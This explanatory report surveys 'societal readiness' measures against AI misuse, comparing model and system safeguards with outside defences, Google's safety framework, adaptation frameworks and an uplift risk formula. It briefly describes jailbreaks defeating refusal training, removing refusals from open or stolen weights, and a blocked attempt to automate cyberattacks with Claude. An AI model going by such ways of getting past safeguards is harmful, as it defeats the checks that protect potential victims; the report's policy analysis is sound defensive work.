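# Societal Readiness for Advanced AI: Reducing Misuse Harm Beyond Model Safeguards

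## What is societal readiness, and where did the idea come from?

Societal readiness is the group of measures against AI misuse that act on the world around an AI system rather than on the system itself. They make misuse harder to carry out, easier to detect or less damaging when it succeeds. Examples include patching the software that runs a power grid, screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new pathogens and teaching people to recognize AI-made scams. The name comes from a paper by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses it for one part of its plan against misuse. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) Another group had described much the same idea a year earlier as societal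 adaptation, and two international expert reports of 2026 call it societal resilience.

A phishing attack shows where these measures apply. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical cybercriminal who uses a general-purpose AI model to write spear-phishing messages, which are emails tailored to particular employees, and gains access to an arms company's sensitive files. The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

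The model's developer can act first by training the model to refuse requests for such messages. If the criminal finds a wording that gets past the training, the developer can still detect the pattern of use and close the account. If that fails too, others have to limit the harm. The arms company can keep its staff's names and contact details hard to find, train them to recognise phishing, flag suspect emails, and restrict the most sensitive files to a few people who each need a colleague's approval to open them. If the theft succeeds, false documents planted on the servers in advance make the stolen files less useful to the buyer. A government can also reduce the incentives for engineers to work for the foreign state, which may need their unwritten know-how to understand the files. These measures by the company and the government are examples of societal readiness.

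Real attackers have tried something similar. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic could intervene because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring them, and the targets would have had to defend themselves.

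### The vocabulary of misuse

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues add that the harm goes against the developer's intent. They distinguish misuse from cases where the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against that intent, or causes harm by mistake.

A model-level safeguard is a change to the model itself that limits misuse. The most common is refusal training. After a model has learned from its main body of data, developers teach it to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals, or pairs of answers with the harmless one marked as better. Users get around this with jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to defeat the training, and Shah and colleagues doubt that any amount of training will make a model fully resistant to them. A more drastic option is to suppress the dangerous capability, for instance by filtering the relevant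 material out of the training data. Complete removal had not yet been achieved when Shah and colleagues wrote.

System-level safeguards are the developer's controls around the model. Monitoring uses automated classifiers or human reviewers to detect attempted misuse, so that the developer can end the conversation, pass it to a weaker model or ban the user. Access restriction limits a dangerous capability to vetted people and purposes. Weight security protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model privately and train away its refusals.

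Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because the developer has published its parameters and anyone can download, run and alter them. Once someone runs a copy on their own computer, the developer can no longer monitor its use or restrict access to it.

Developers justify releasing a model with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can argue from inability, using tests to show that the model gives attackers too little uplift to matter. Uplift is the extra risk that access to an AI system adds to what attackers could already do. For a more capable model, the developer has to argue from control, showing that the safeguards hold when skilled testers attack them. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers layer several, a practice known as defence in depth.

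### Google DeepMind's chapter on misuse

In their chapter on misuse, Shah and colleagues focus on access, with the stated objective of making it difficult or unappealing for bad actors to get at the dangerous capabilities of powerful models. They begin by working out how people could do severe harm with AI and testing whether a model is capable enough to help. They then cover refusal training, capability suppression, monitoring, access restriction and weight security in some detail. The passage on societal readiness comes after these and is less than a page long.

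Societal readiness assumes that an attacker may get the AI's help despite model safeguards. It aims to keep severe harm difficult, so that causing it still takes substantial resources and capabilities even with that help. For example, an AI model might tell a criminal exactly how to break into a power utility through a known flaw. If the utility has already repaired the flaw, the advice is of little use, and the criminal still needs time, money and skilled accomplices. Shah and colleagues propose using AI for defence as well, so that the capabilities that create the danger also shift the offence-defence balance (the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend) towards defence.

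They give seven examples in three fields:

- Against biological attacks, they suggest early detection of pandemics, either by analysing openly available data, as the monitoring system EPIWATCH does, or by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and looking for fragments that multiply at a near-exponential rate. They also suggest a privacy-preserving system through which people could report infections and follow their own level of risk.
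- Against cyberattacks, they propose working with the companies that run critical national infrastructure to patch vulnerabilities, writing hardened software, and improving the systems that detect intrusions so that they raise fewer false alarms.
- Against AI-driven persuasion, they propose anti-scam tools such as SynthID, which watermarks and identifies AI-generated content, and tools against misinformation, such as an equivalent of community notes (corrections that users attach to social media posts) for the whole internet.

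Shah and colleagues offer these as suggestions and do not estimate how much risk any of them would remove. In the text, they list societal readiness among the components of a safety case, after safeguards and weight security, but in the caption of the chapter's overview figure they name only weight security and model-level and system-level mitigations as the means of blocking bad actors. The omission is consistent with the stated objective, since hardening a power grid does not limit access to a model. However, it leaves the figure without the only part of the plan meant for cases where access controls fail.

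### What became of it in Google's safety framework

The 2025 paper is research, while Google's working rules are in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The misuse levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

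Google lists two categories of mitigation for models that reach these levels. Security mitigations protect the weights. Deployment mitigations include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). Societal readiness is not a category anywhere in the framework. The nearest link is a footnote to the list of deployment measures, which refers readers to the misuse chapter of the 2025 paper.

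Google takes society's defences into account when deciding how securely model weights should be stored. It recommends a degree of security for each critical level, on a scale that follows one from the research organisation RAND. All three misuse areas get "Security level 2+", which should hold against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google concedes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model with dangerous cyber capabilities. It still considers stronger security probably unwarranted, because that would hinder innovation and because automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation" could counter the effects of a theft. For manipulation, it cites the slower pace of the harm and "the viability of social defenses". For weapons of mass destruction, Google argues that defences against some threats are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging.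 It still recommends the same level because it thinks the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it.

So in two of the three areas, Google justifies lighter protection of the weights partly by an assumption about readiness. It does not say who should build these defences or how it would check that they exist. Before a release, it assesses the remaining risk using factors such as the effectiveness of its safeguards, the scale of the deployment, the capabilities of other public models and past incidents. It does not name the state of defences outside the company as a factor, although it could consider them under the likely "consequences" of misuse.

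### Older and newer names

The idea behind societal readiness predates current AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development, in which societies try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, because the order in which they arrive matters. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favours rapid progress in technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Bernardi and colleagues cite Buterin when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive AI and give others access to it. Both ideas are mainly about what to invent first, whereas readiness also includes many measures that need no invention, such as phishing drills and backup generators for hospitals.

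Bernardi and colleagues gave the idea its fullest early statement in May 2024. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. They contrast this with "capability-modifying" interventions, which change what developers build or who gets it. The distinction is modelled on climate policy, where mitigation cuts emissions and adaptation prepares people for the warming that happens regardless. They quote an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. They observe that most effort on the risks of more advanced AI systems had gone into modifying capabilities.

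They want a better balance mainly because powerful models get cheaper to make. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to ever smaller actors, eventually perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. They add that safeguards fail, and that restricting a capability such as knowledge of virology also gets in the way of students and of scientists fighting disease.

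Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptive measures into those that avoid a harmful use, those that defend against its first effects and those that remedy the damage. They reserve the word "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep adapting, which means it can repeatedly identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice and measure whether it worked. The paper is conceptual. They illustrate the scheme with election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and they state that they make no claim about the merits of the measures they list.

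DeepMind's idea of readiness partly overlaps with this earlier idea of adaptation. Shah and colleagues mean using AI to defend against severe misuse. Bernardi and colleagues include any change society makes, from criminal law to staff training, and cover accidents as well as misuse.

By 2026, "resilience" had become the usual term in international reports. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define societal resilience as the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and other harms caused by AI. For example, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist a cyberattack. Dividing a network into sealed-off segments helps it absorb one, because the critical parts keep running while staff isolate the infected ones. Offline backups let it recover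 without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident helps others adapt.

*Societal Readiness for Advanced AI* describes the efforts so far as "uneven and largely untested". Protocols for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while algorithms that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work when AI is involved, and the report's examples come from precedents that didn't involve AI. The record of multi-factor authentication against ordinary intruders, for example, doesn't show how well it works against intruders who use AI. Part of the problem is that the risks themselves are poorly measured, which makes it hard to design defences against the right ones.

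### Why resilience became a fourth pillar

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that early evidence suggested existing frontier models (the most capable at the time) did not meaningfully add to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. That assessment is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that later in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

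The first edition of the Singapore Consensus, in 2025, divided AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries met again in May 2026, and in the edition dated July they added societal resilience as a fourth pillar. Bengio and colleagues write there that they did so because growing incidents of misuse and malfunction show that prevention alone is not enough.

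They report that misuse incidents have grown "precipitously", especially cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and "nudification" (using AI to make fake nude images of real people). On some benchmarks, models have outperformed PhD-level experts in capabilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and developers distribute them with safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. Several developers say their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of biological risk. In some critical software, new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found by more than 1,000%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is one of the models behind the concern about cyberattacks. In July 2026 the contributors wrote that scientists broadly expected capabilities at its level to spread, in some cases through open-weight models, and disrupt cybersecurity within months.

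A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can help someone build a working weapon, and the contributors warn that such tests translate poorly to real settings. The surge in discovered vulnerabilities is good news when defenders find and repair them. The argument from open-weight models is harder to discount. By common benchmarks, these models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and users can remove their safeguards with relative ease. If that lag holds, a company's safeguards on its best model keep the capability out of general circulation for a year at most. Because preventing misuse of open-weight models is difficult, the contributors call research on resilience to misuse essential.

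The fourth pillar, incident response and resilience, is broader than DeepMind's category. The contributors want companies and governments to prepare for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, steer the offence-defence balance towards safety, share incident reports, improve public understanding of AI and help institutions recover from disruption. These measures are all readiness in the sense of the phishing example. But the pillar also includes the monitoring of users by AI companies, which is a system-level safeguard, as well as identity systems for AI agents and outside scrutiny of the models that developers run internally.

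## Which measures count as societal readiness, and which do not?

An AI company can monitor its users for signs of misuse, and a government can teach the public to recognise AI-made scams, a goal listed in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. These measures act at different points in an attack, and only the teaching would help against a criminal who switches to another AI model. Bernardi and colleagues' framework locates such measures by tracing a harm from the building of an AI system to its final consequences and looking for places where people can intervene.

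### From capability to impact

Their chain has five stages. In development, someone builds a system with a certain capability. In diffusion, that capability becomes available to various users. In use, someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm. In a case of misuse, the initial harm is the first success of the attacker's plan, and the impact is the damage that follows, which one might measure in lives, money or national security.

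Measures that act before development or diffusion modify capabilities. Adaptation acts later. Avoidance reduces harmful use, defence reduces the initial harm after that use occurs, and remedy reduces the impact after the initial harm occurs.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's writers, applies the chain to an AI system that can largely automate the writing of convincing phishing emails for financial scams. The table follows such a scam from start to finish and lists measures from the paper and the essay.

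| Stage | What happens | What people can do to prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing personal emails | Train the model to refuse requests for scam messages |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Release it in stages and close the accounts of customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal uses it to write to thousands of people | Avoidance: enforce fraud laws visibly, and make contact details hard to find |
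| Initial harm | A recipient gives away a password | Defence: improve spam filters and public awareness |
| Impact | The criminal takes the victim's money | Remedy: insure or compensate victims |

Avoidance can deny the attacker something the attack requires, such as the victims' addresses, or make the attack less attractive through a credible threat of punishment. Courts punish people after a crime, but Bernardi and colleagues still class punishment as avoidance because the prospect of it deters people beforehand. Remedy can in principle undo all the damage to the victim. For example, if an insurer refunds stolen money, the victim ends up no poorer, and many policyholders share the cost.

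The line between defence and remedy depends on which event one picks as the initial harm. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on a programme that gives defenders early access to a strong model, describes a case in which an attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The model helped the bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank's response was a remedy if the initial harm was the loss of the email account, but a defence if it was the theft of money. Bernardi and colleagues accept this kind of ambiguity and advise people to choose the use, harm or impact that concerns them, then define the other stages around it. The labels matter less than the gaps they help to identify. For example, a bank that relies entirely on spam filters has no further protection once a customer has given away a password.

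### Choosing measures and checking them

The chain helps people think of possible measures, but not decide which to adopt. Bernardi and colleagues propose making that decision through a three-step cycle that a society has to keep repeating as AI changes.

The cycle begins with assessing the risks. Analysts write a threat model, which describes how a particular AI system could lead to a particular harm, and refine it as information arrives. Developers can report large training runs before a model exists, test the model for dangerous capabilities before release, and publish statistics on its use afterwards. Incident reports show which harms have occurred. Early information gives defenders more time. For example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread.

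Researchers next look for possible responses and compare them. Sometimes they have to invent one, such as airbags for car crashes. The comparison should include costs and any effect on legitimate activity, and the evidence can come from modelling, controlled trials or natural experiments. For example, a company could test a stricter phishing filter in half of its offices, then count the scams that got through and the genuine messages the filter blocked.

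The last step is to put the chosen response into practice and measure the result, so that those in charge can expand, change or drop it. This can be slow even when the facts are clear. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to adopt measures against smoking after people widely understood its harms.

The essay offers road safety as a more encouraging precedent. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The essay credits speed limits, awareness campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving, along with seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones. The last three are changes to the car itself, so they resemble safeguards built into a model. The fall in deaths is evidence for combining both kinds of measure, but it doesn't show how much adaptation would have achieved alone.

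### A test of membership

Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation, which holds AI capabilities and their spread fixed, is precise but hard to apply to a particular measure. A more practical test is whether the measure would still protect people if the attacker used a different model with no safeguards. Measures that pass this test count as societal readiness. The rest are model-level safeguards, system-level safeguards or other restrictions on AI capabilities.

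Attackers can often switch to another model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, and that licences offer little protection. Chinese researchers allegedly put Meta's models to military use even though the licence prohibited it. The paper also compares two models from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks that July. Those benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous in that respect, but it was still a strong alternative for an attacker whom Anthropic had turned away.

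*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction in terms of the attacker's effort. Safeguards on a developer's service increase the effort needed to get harmful help despite them (the evasion cost). Societal measures lower the attacker's probability of success, with or without AI assistance, or the expected harm of a successful attack, but leave that effort unchanged.

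The test does not assess how well a measure works. A staff kitchen poster warning about phishing passes even if nobody reads it, while a model's refusal fails even if it turns away thousands of casual fraudsters.

### Borderline cases

**DNA order screening** counts as a societal readiness measure. Someone planning a biological attack may need a physical piece of DNA whichever model gave them the instructions, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. Screening only affects people who buy from a supplier that screens. Shah and colleagues discuss it outside their passage on societal readiness, as an example of monitoring in another industry that AI developers could learn from.

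Whether **identity checks** count as societal readiness depends on who makes them. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies the identity of people who use its models for security work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer requests and can help analyse a program without its source code. A criminal who fails OpenAI's check can try another company's model or download one, so the check is a system-level safeguard rather than societal readiness. A DNA supplier can make a similar check to confirm that a customer is a legitimate scientist. This check counts as readiness because switching models doesn't help a criminal get the DNA.

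**Early access for defenders** combines a safeguard with readiness. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more, provided they met its security requirements. Restricting access to the model does not count as readiness, but the repairs do, because an installed fix closes that flaw to attackers using any model. Anthropic gave a similar reason for the programme in May, when it said it expected other companies to build equally capable models soon and warned that a release without strong safeguards would make flawed software much cheaper to exploit.

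The restriction supports readiness indirectly, by giving defenders time to make the repairs. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for this reason, although they class it as a capability-modifying measure. But finding a flaw doesn't make users any safer until defenders repair it.

**Watermarks** are marks in text, images or sound that let software identify the content as AI-generated. Shah and colleagues list the watermarking tool SynthID as societal readiness. Bernardi and colleagues classify watermarking as a measure that modifies capabilities, and the test supports their classification because a scammer can choose a model that adds no watermark. Watermarks can still expose careless users of mainstream services.

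Other ways of checking content do count as societal readiness. A camera or editing program can attach a record of a photograph's origin, which lets viewers verify genuine pictures without cooperation from forgers. Detection software that looks for other traces of AI generation also counts, to the extent that it works on models its makers have never seen.

**Developers' published threat reports** describe how people have tried to misuse their models. A developer gathers the evidence by monitoring its own service, which is a system-level safeguard, but defenders can use the findings whichever model attackers use. If a report explains how a gang imitates suppliers' invoices, companies can warn their accountants, and the warning stays useful when the next gang uses a different model. Companies can do little with a report that gives only the number of accounts closed. Developers also can't report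 on people who run downloaded models privately, because they never see that use.

Confidential reports to governments have the same mixed status. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories of an EU code of practice, who commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Reports of either kind are part of the first step of the cycle and protect people only after somebody acts on them.

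**Criminal law** counts as societal readiness when it prohibits the harmful act itself. A fraud law, for example, covers a scam whether the offender used a safeguarded model, an altered one or no AI at all. A law that requires developers to add safeguards or forbids them to release a model does not count, because it acts on the models or on access to them. Laws against the harmful act work better when offenders fear being caught. Shah and colleagues warn that AI could help offenders evade surveillance, although it may also help investigators. Bernardi and colleagues add that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do.

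**Limits on computing power** mostly don't count as societal readiness. A cap on training can stop a company from building a dangerous model, but it does nothing about an attacker who already has one. Limits on running models are harder to classify. A gang that wants to hold personal conversations with a million targets needs a lot of computing power, even if the model is free. When a cloud provider refuses to serve a known gang, that counts as readiness because it denies the gang a necessary resource, much as a DNA supplier does. A general ceiling on how much computing power any customer may rent falls outside readiness because it limits who has the capability, which Bernardi and colleagues hold fixed in their definition. Neither measure stops attackers who own enough computers.

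### How wide to draw the boundary

The test doesn't specify which harms to include or whether a defence has to use AI. Shah and colleagues include only AI-driven defences against severe harm. A strict reading of that definition excludes phishing drills and fraud law. But elsewhere in the paper, they describe laws, police forces and social norms as fairly effective at preventing deliberate, severe harm, and worry that AI could disrupt them faster than the institutions can adapt.

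Bernardi and colleagues include unintended harms. In one of their examples, companies and governments hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems because each handover looks efficient, until people can no longer oversee the results. The adaptations they suggest include limits on automation in high-stakes fields, mandatory human oversight and protection for whistleblowers. They distinguish their scope from that of Kapoor and co-authors, who wrote in 2024 only about society's defences against misuse. They also mention Krier's still narrower 2024 proposal, which concerned using frontier models to improve those defences.

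The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends resilience to economic shocks. It suggests responding to job losses by monitoring which occupations are at risk and providing unemployment insurance and retraining. It groups these measures under the same four functions (resist, absorb, recover and adapt) as its measures against cyberattacks. It also covers accidental AI failures, and recommends keeping people involved so that critical functions continue after an attack, an error or unexpected behaviour. The membership test cannot classify measures against unemployment or accidental failure because it assumes an attacker who can switch models.

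Özcan and colleagues' list of "societal preparedness" measures mainly addresses misuse. They recommend public education about scams and deepfakes, government teams that respond to AI-related incidents, and closer oversight of laboratory equipment and precursor materials. They also recommend regular exercises that simulate the misuse of open-weight models, which would let defenders rehearse under the conditions the test assumes.

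This report uses a scope close to theirs. Societal readiness covers any measure that passes the test and protects against deliberate misuse by people, whether or not it uses AI, and whether the harm is a stolen pension or an epidemic. Many such measures also help when there is no attacker. A hospital's backup generator works after a storm as well as after a cyberattack, but an attacker may also try to disable it.

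## How does readiness lower risk in ways that model safeguards cannot?

Safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and account bans slow an attacker down, while readiness makes the attack less likely to succeed or less damaging. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, gives a formula for misuse risk with separate terms for these effects. The formula is meant to help developers judge whether an AI assistant's safeguards are good enough, and the paper discusses societal measures only briefly. But the formula also shows how readiness can lower risk in ways those safeguards can't.

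### The uplift model

The model covers one type of attack at a time. The attackers are novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice's effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The formula has these parts:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from each successful attempt, in deaths, money or some other unit.
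- *T* is the time an attacker invests in an attempt. Some attackers give up sooner than others, and the density f(t) describes how common each length of time t is.
- p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t. It has three versions: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for an assistant without safeguards, and p_post for an assistant with them.
- E(r) is the extra time that safeguards cost an attacker who wants answers to r harmful requests.

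The risk is the expected damage per year:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the probability of success over attempts of different lengths, weighting each length by the share of attackers who persist that long. Multiplying by *a* gives the expected number of successes, and multiplying that number by *D* gives the expected damage. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

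Equation 2, for the risk without the assistant, contains p_pre where these definitions require p_none. Using it as printed would mean subtracting the risk with an unsafeguarded assistant, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would produce a negative uplift. The calculations below use p_none.

The paper models safeguards as a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using an unsafeguarded assistant makes two useful requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 30 days and 60 requests. If safeguards add 20 days, the novice needs 50 days to reach the same 5%. In the paper's notation, p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where r is the number of requests, Q is the number of requests per day, E(r) is the number of days safeguards add over r requests, and p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards. Safeguards lower the risk because many attackers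 will have given up before day 50.

To estimate E, the developer pays skilled testers to act as attackers and records how long they take to get each harmful request answered. It then adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans. Refusal training, monitoring and bans therefore all affect the same term, E.

Readiness lowers D or p and leaves E unchanged. For example, offline backups lower D, and a software repair lowers p. A defence that halves p_pre for every length of attempt also halves p_post, because the model derives the p_post curve from the p_pre curve.

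### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Attackers make 10 attempts a year (*a* = 10), and each success does 100 units of damage (*D* = 100), where a unit might be a million dollars. A single average probability *p* replaces the integral to keep the arithmetic simple, so *R* = *aDp*.

| Situation | Probability of success | Risk | Risk if defences halve *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.01 | 10 | 5 |
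| Assistant without safeguards | 0.05 | 50 | 25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.02 | 20 | 10 |

The safeguards reduce the risk from 50 to 20. Even perfect safeguards could not reduce it below 10, because an attacker who gets nothing useful from the assistant can still work without it. Halving the damage is not limited in this way, because it lowers the risk in every row, including the risk from people who never use AI.

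The effects of the safeguards and the defences multiply. The safeguards remove 60% of the original 50 units of damage a year, and the defences remove half of the remaining 20, which leaves 10. The defences prevent 10 units a year while the safeguards hold, but 25 if the safeguards fail completely.

If someone releases an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards and every attacker switches to it, the risk returns to 50, however good the first company's safeguards are. Halving *D* still halves the risk, to 25. If only half of the attackers switch, the risk is 35 without the defences and 17.5 with them.

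It is uncertain how many attackers would switch to a model with weaker safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a company adds to the total risk by weakening its safeguards when a rival already offers a similar model with weaker ones. The company would add no misuse risk only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could easily move to it and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions because attackers may know only the famous models and may struggle to set up an open-weight one. The third is unlikely to hold because attackers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths. Safeguards on a popular service therefore keep some of their value after an unsafeguarded alternative appears.

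Attackers can also switch targets, which weakens readiness in much the same way. Suppose the defence halves the damage from an attack on a hospital, but its coverage, the share of hospitals that have installed it, is only 60%. If attackers choose hospitals at random, the average damage falls by 30%, and the risk with safeguards falls from 20 to 14. If they look for unprotected hospitals, the risk stays close to 20. The halving in the table assumes that the defence reaches every target or that attackers can't tell which ones lack it.

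### Why uplift alone can mislead

Some defences work only against attackers who don't use AI. For example, a government might remove a dangerous manual from libraries and websites after AI models have learned its contents. In the worked example, suppose this halves an unaided attacker's probability of success, from 0.01 to 0.005, and changes nothing else. The risk without AI falls from 10 to 5, while the risk with the safeguarded assistant stays at 20. Uplift, the difference between them, rises from 10 to 15.

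Nobody is in more danger than before, but if the developer had promised to keep uplift below 12, it would now be in breach and might have to withdraw the model. By contrast, a defence that halves *D* halves both the uplift and the risk with AI. To judge a defence, one therefore has to look at the risk with AI, the risk without it, and the difference between them.

Uplift can also look reassuringly small because the baseline risk has risen. If the unsafeguarded open-weight model has already raised the risk to 50, a company with an equally capable model could remove its own safeguards and report zero uplift, even though the total risk would still be five times that of a world without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of roughly 2023 technology with one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline,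 each new model can seem safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase overall risk and its own safeguards remained more protective than the rival's. Williams and colleagues warn that such comparisons are hard to make accurately, and that small increases in risk from many companies could add up.

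Measuring the added risk still makes sense when a company is deciding whether to release a particular model. Cyberattacks happened before AI, and a company should not have to answer for all of them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that limits usually refer to the absolute increase that AI causes in such risks, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same idea to open releases, so a model that only repeats what cheap tools already offer adds little risk. It adds that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such tools.

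Williams and colleagues add that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, since catastrophes are rare and provide little data. Older industries still set limits on total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the British nuclear industry, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. A country needs an estimate of total risk to know whether its defences are keeping up with AI, because the total can rise while measured uplift stays the same.

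### Safeguards and readiness compared

The formula shows how far each measure could reduce risk, but leaves out who has to act and what that requires of them. In the table, "safeguards" includes changes to a model and controls around it.

| | Safeguards | Societal readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models are covered | One developer's models, as long as attackers can't alter their own copies | All models, including downloaded and stolen ones |
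| Who acts | A small number of AI companies | Software makers, suppliers, hospitals, banks, governments and the public |
| Who pays | Mainly the developer | Many organisations and taxpayers |
| Speed of change | Often days or weeks | Days for an urgent software repair, years for new laws or equipment |
| Effect on legitimate users | Some harmless requests fail, and some researchers lose useful capabilities | AI remains available, but other activities may need extra checks |
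| Typical failure | Attackers get past the safeguards or choose another model | Attackers find a target that the defence hasn't reached |

Safeguards have a clear advantage in speed. The hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* updates its models every 24 hours to fix newly discovered weaknesses. If that isn't enough, it can restrict access to the assistant, and it commits to bringing the risk back under control within a month. In the paper's simulation, the safeguards suddenly become useless, but the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because attempts already under way need time to succeed. A month is therefore fast enough. Clymer and colleagues caution that this margin disappears if an attacker can cause severe harm within days.

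Readiness usually takes longer because thousands of organisations have to act separately. Even in software, where a repair can be ready within days, people may not be able to keep up. Lambert (2026) describes a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures called "Black October" in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He mentions a report that cyber first responders were under strain, and expects the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. A society may then know what to repair but lack the staff to do it.

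Safeguards burden legitimate users. According to Shah and colleagues, monitoring that catches more misuse may also flag more harmless queries, slow the model's answers or cost a lot to run. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model also hinders legitimate research, and Bernardi and colleagues hope that adaptation will make some of these restrictions unnecessary. But readiness burdens honest people too. For example, an employee who needs a colleague's approval to open a sensitive file loses time even if no attack ever comes.

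Developers may also drop safeguards because of their cost. Williams and colleagues point out that safeguards can be expensive and slow to build, and that companies may fear falling behind rivals who do without them. By contrast, a hospital has less reason to give up its backups when neighbouring hospitals have none, since attackers may then target them instead. The incentive to keep a defence is weaker when it mostly protects other people, as early detection of epidemics does.

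### Risks from tools and data around the model

A developer tests its model before release and estimates how much the model would help an attacker. Users can then make the same model more capable by changing what surrounds it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe three main ways in which this happens:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computing power each time the model answers. With one new technique, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-4B performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
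- **Systems gain** comes from connecting the model to tools or to other models. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such system to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it.
- **Asset gain** comes from resources that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. Its size is hard to estimate because outsiders can't study these resources. But Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power for training.

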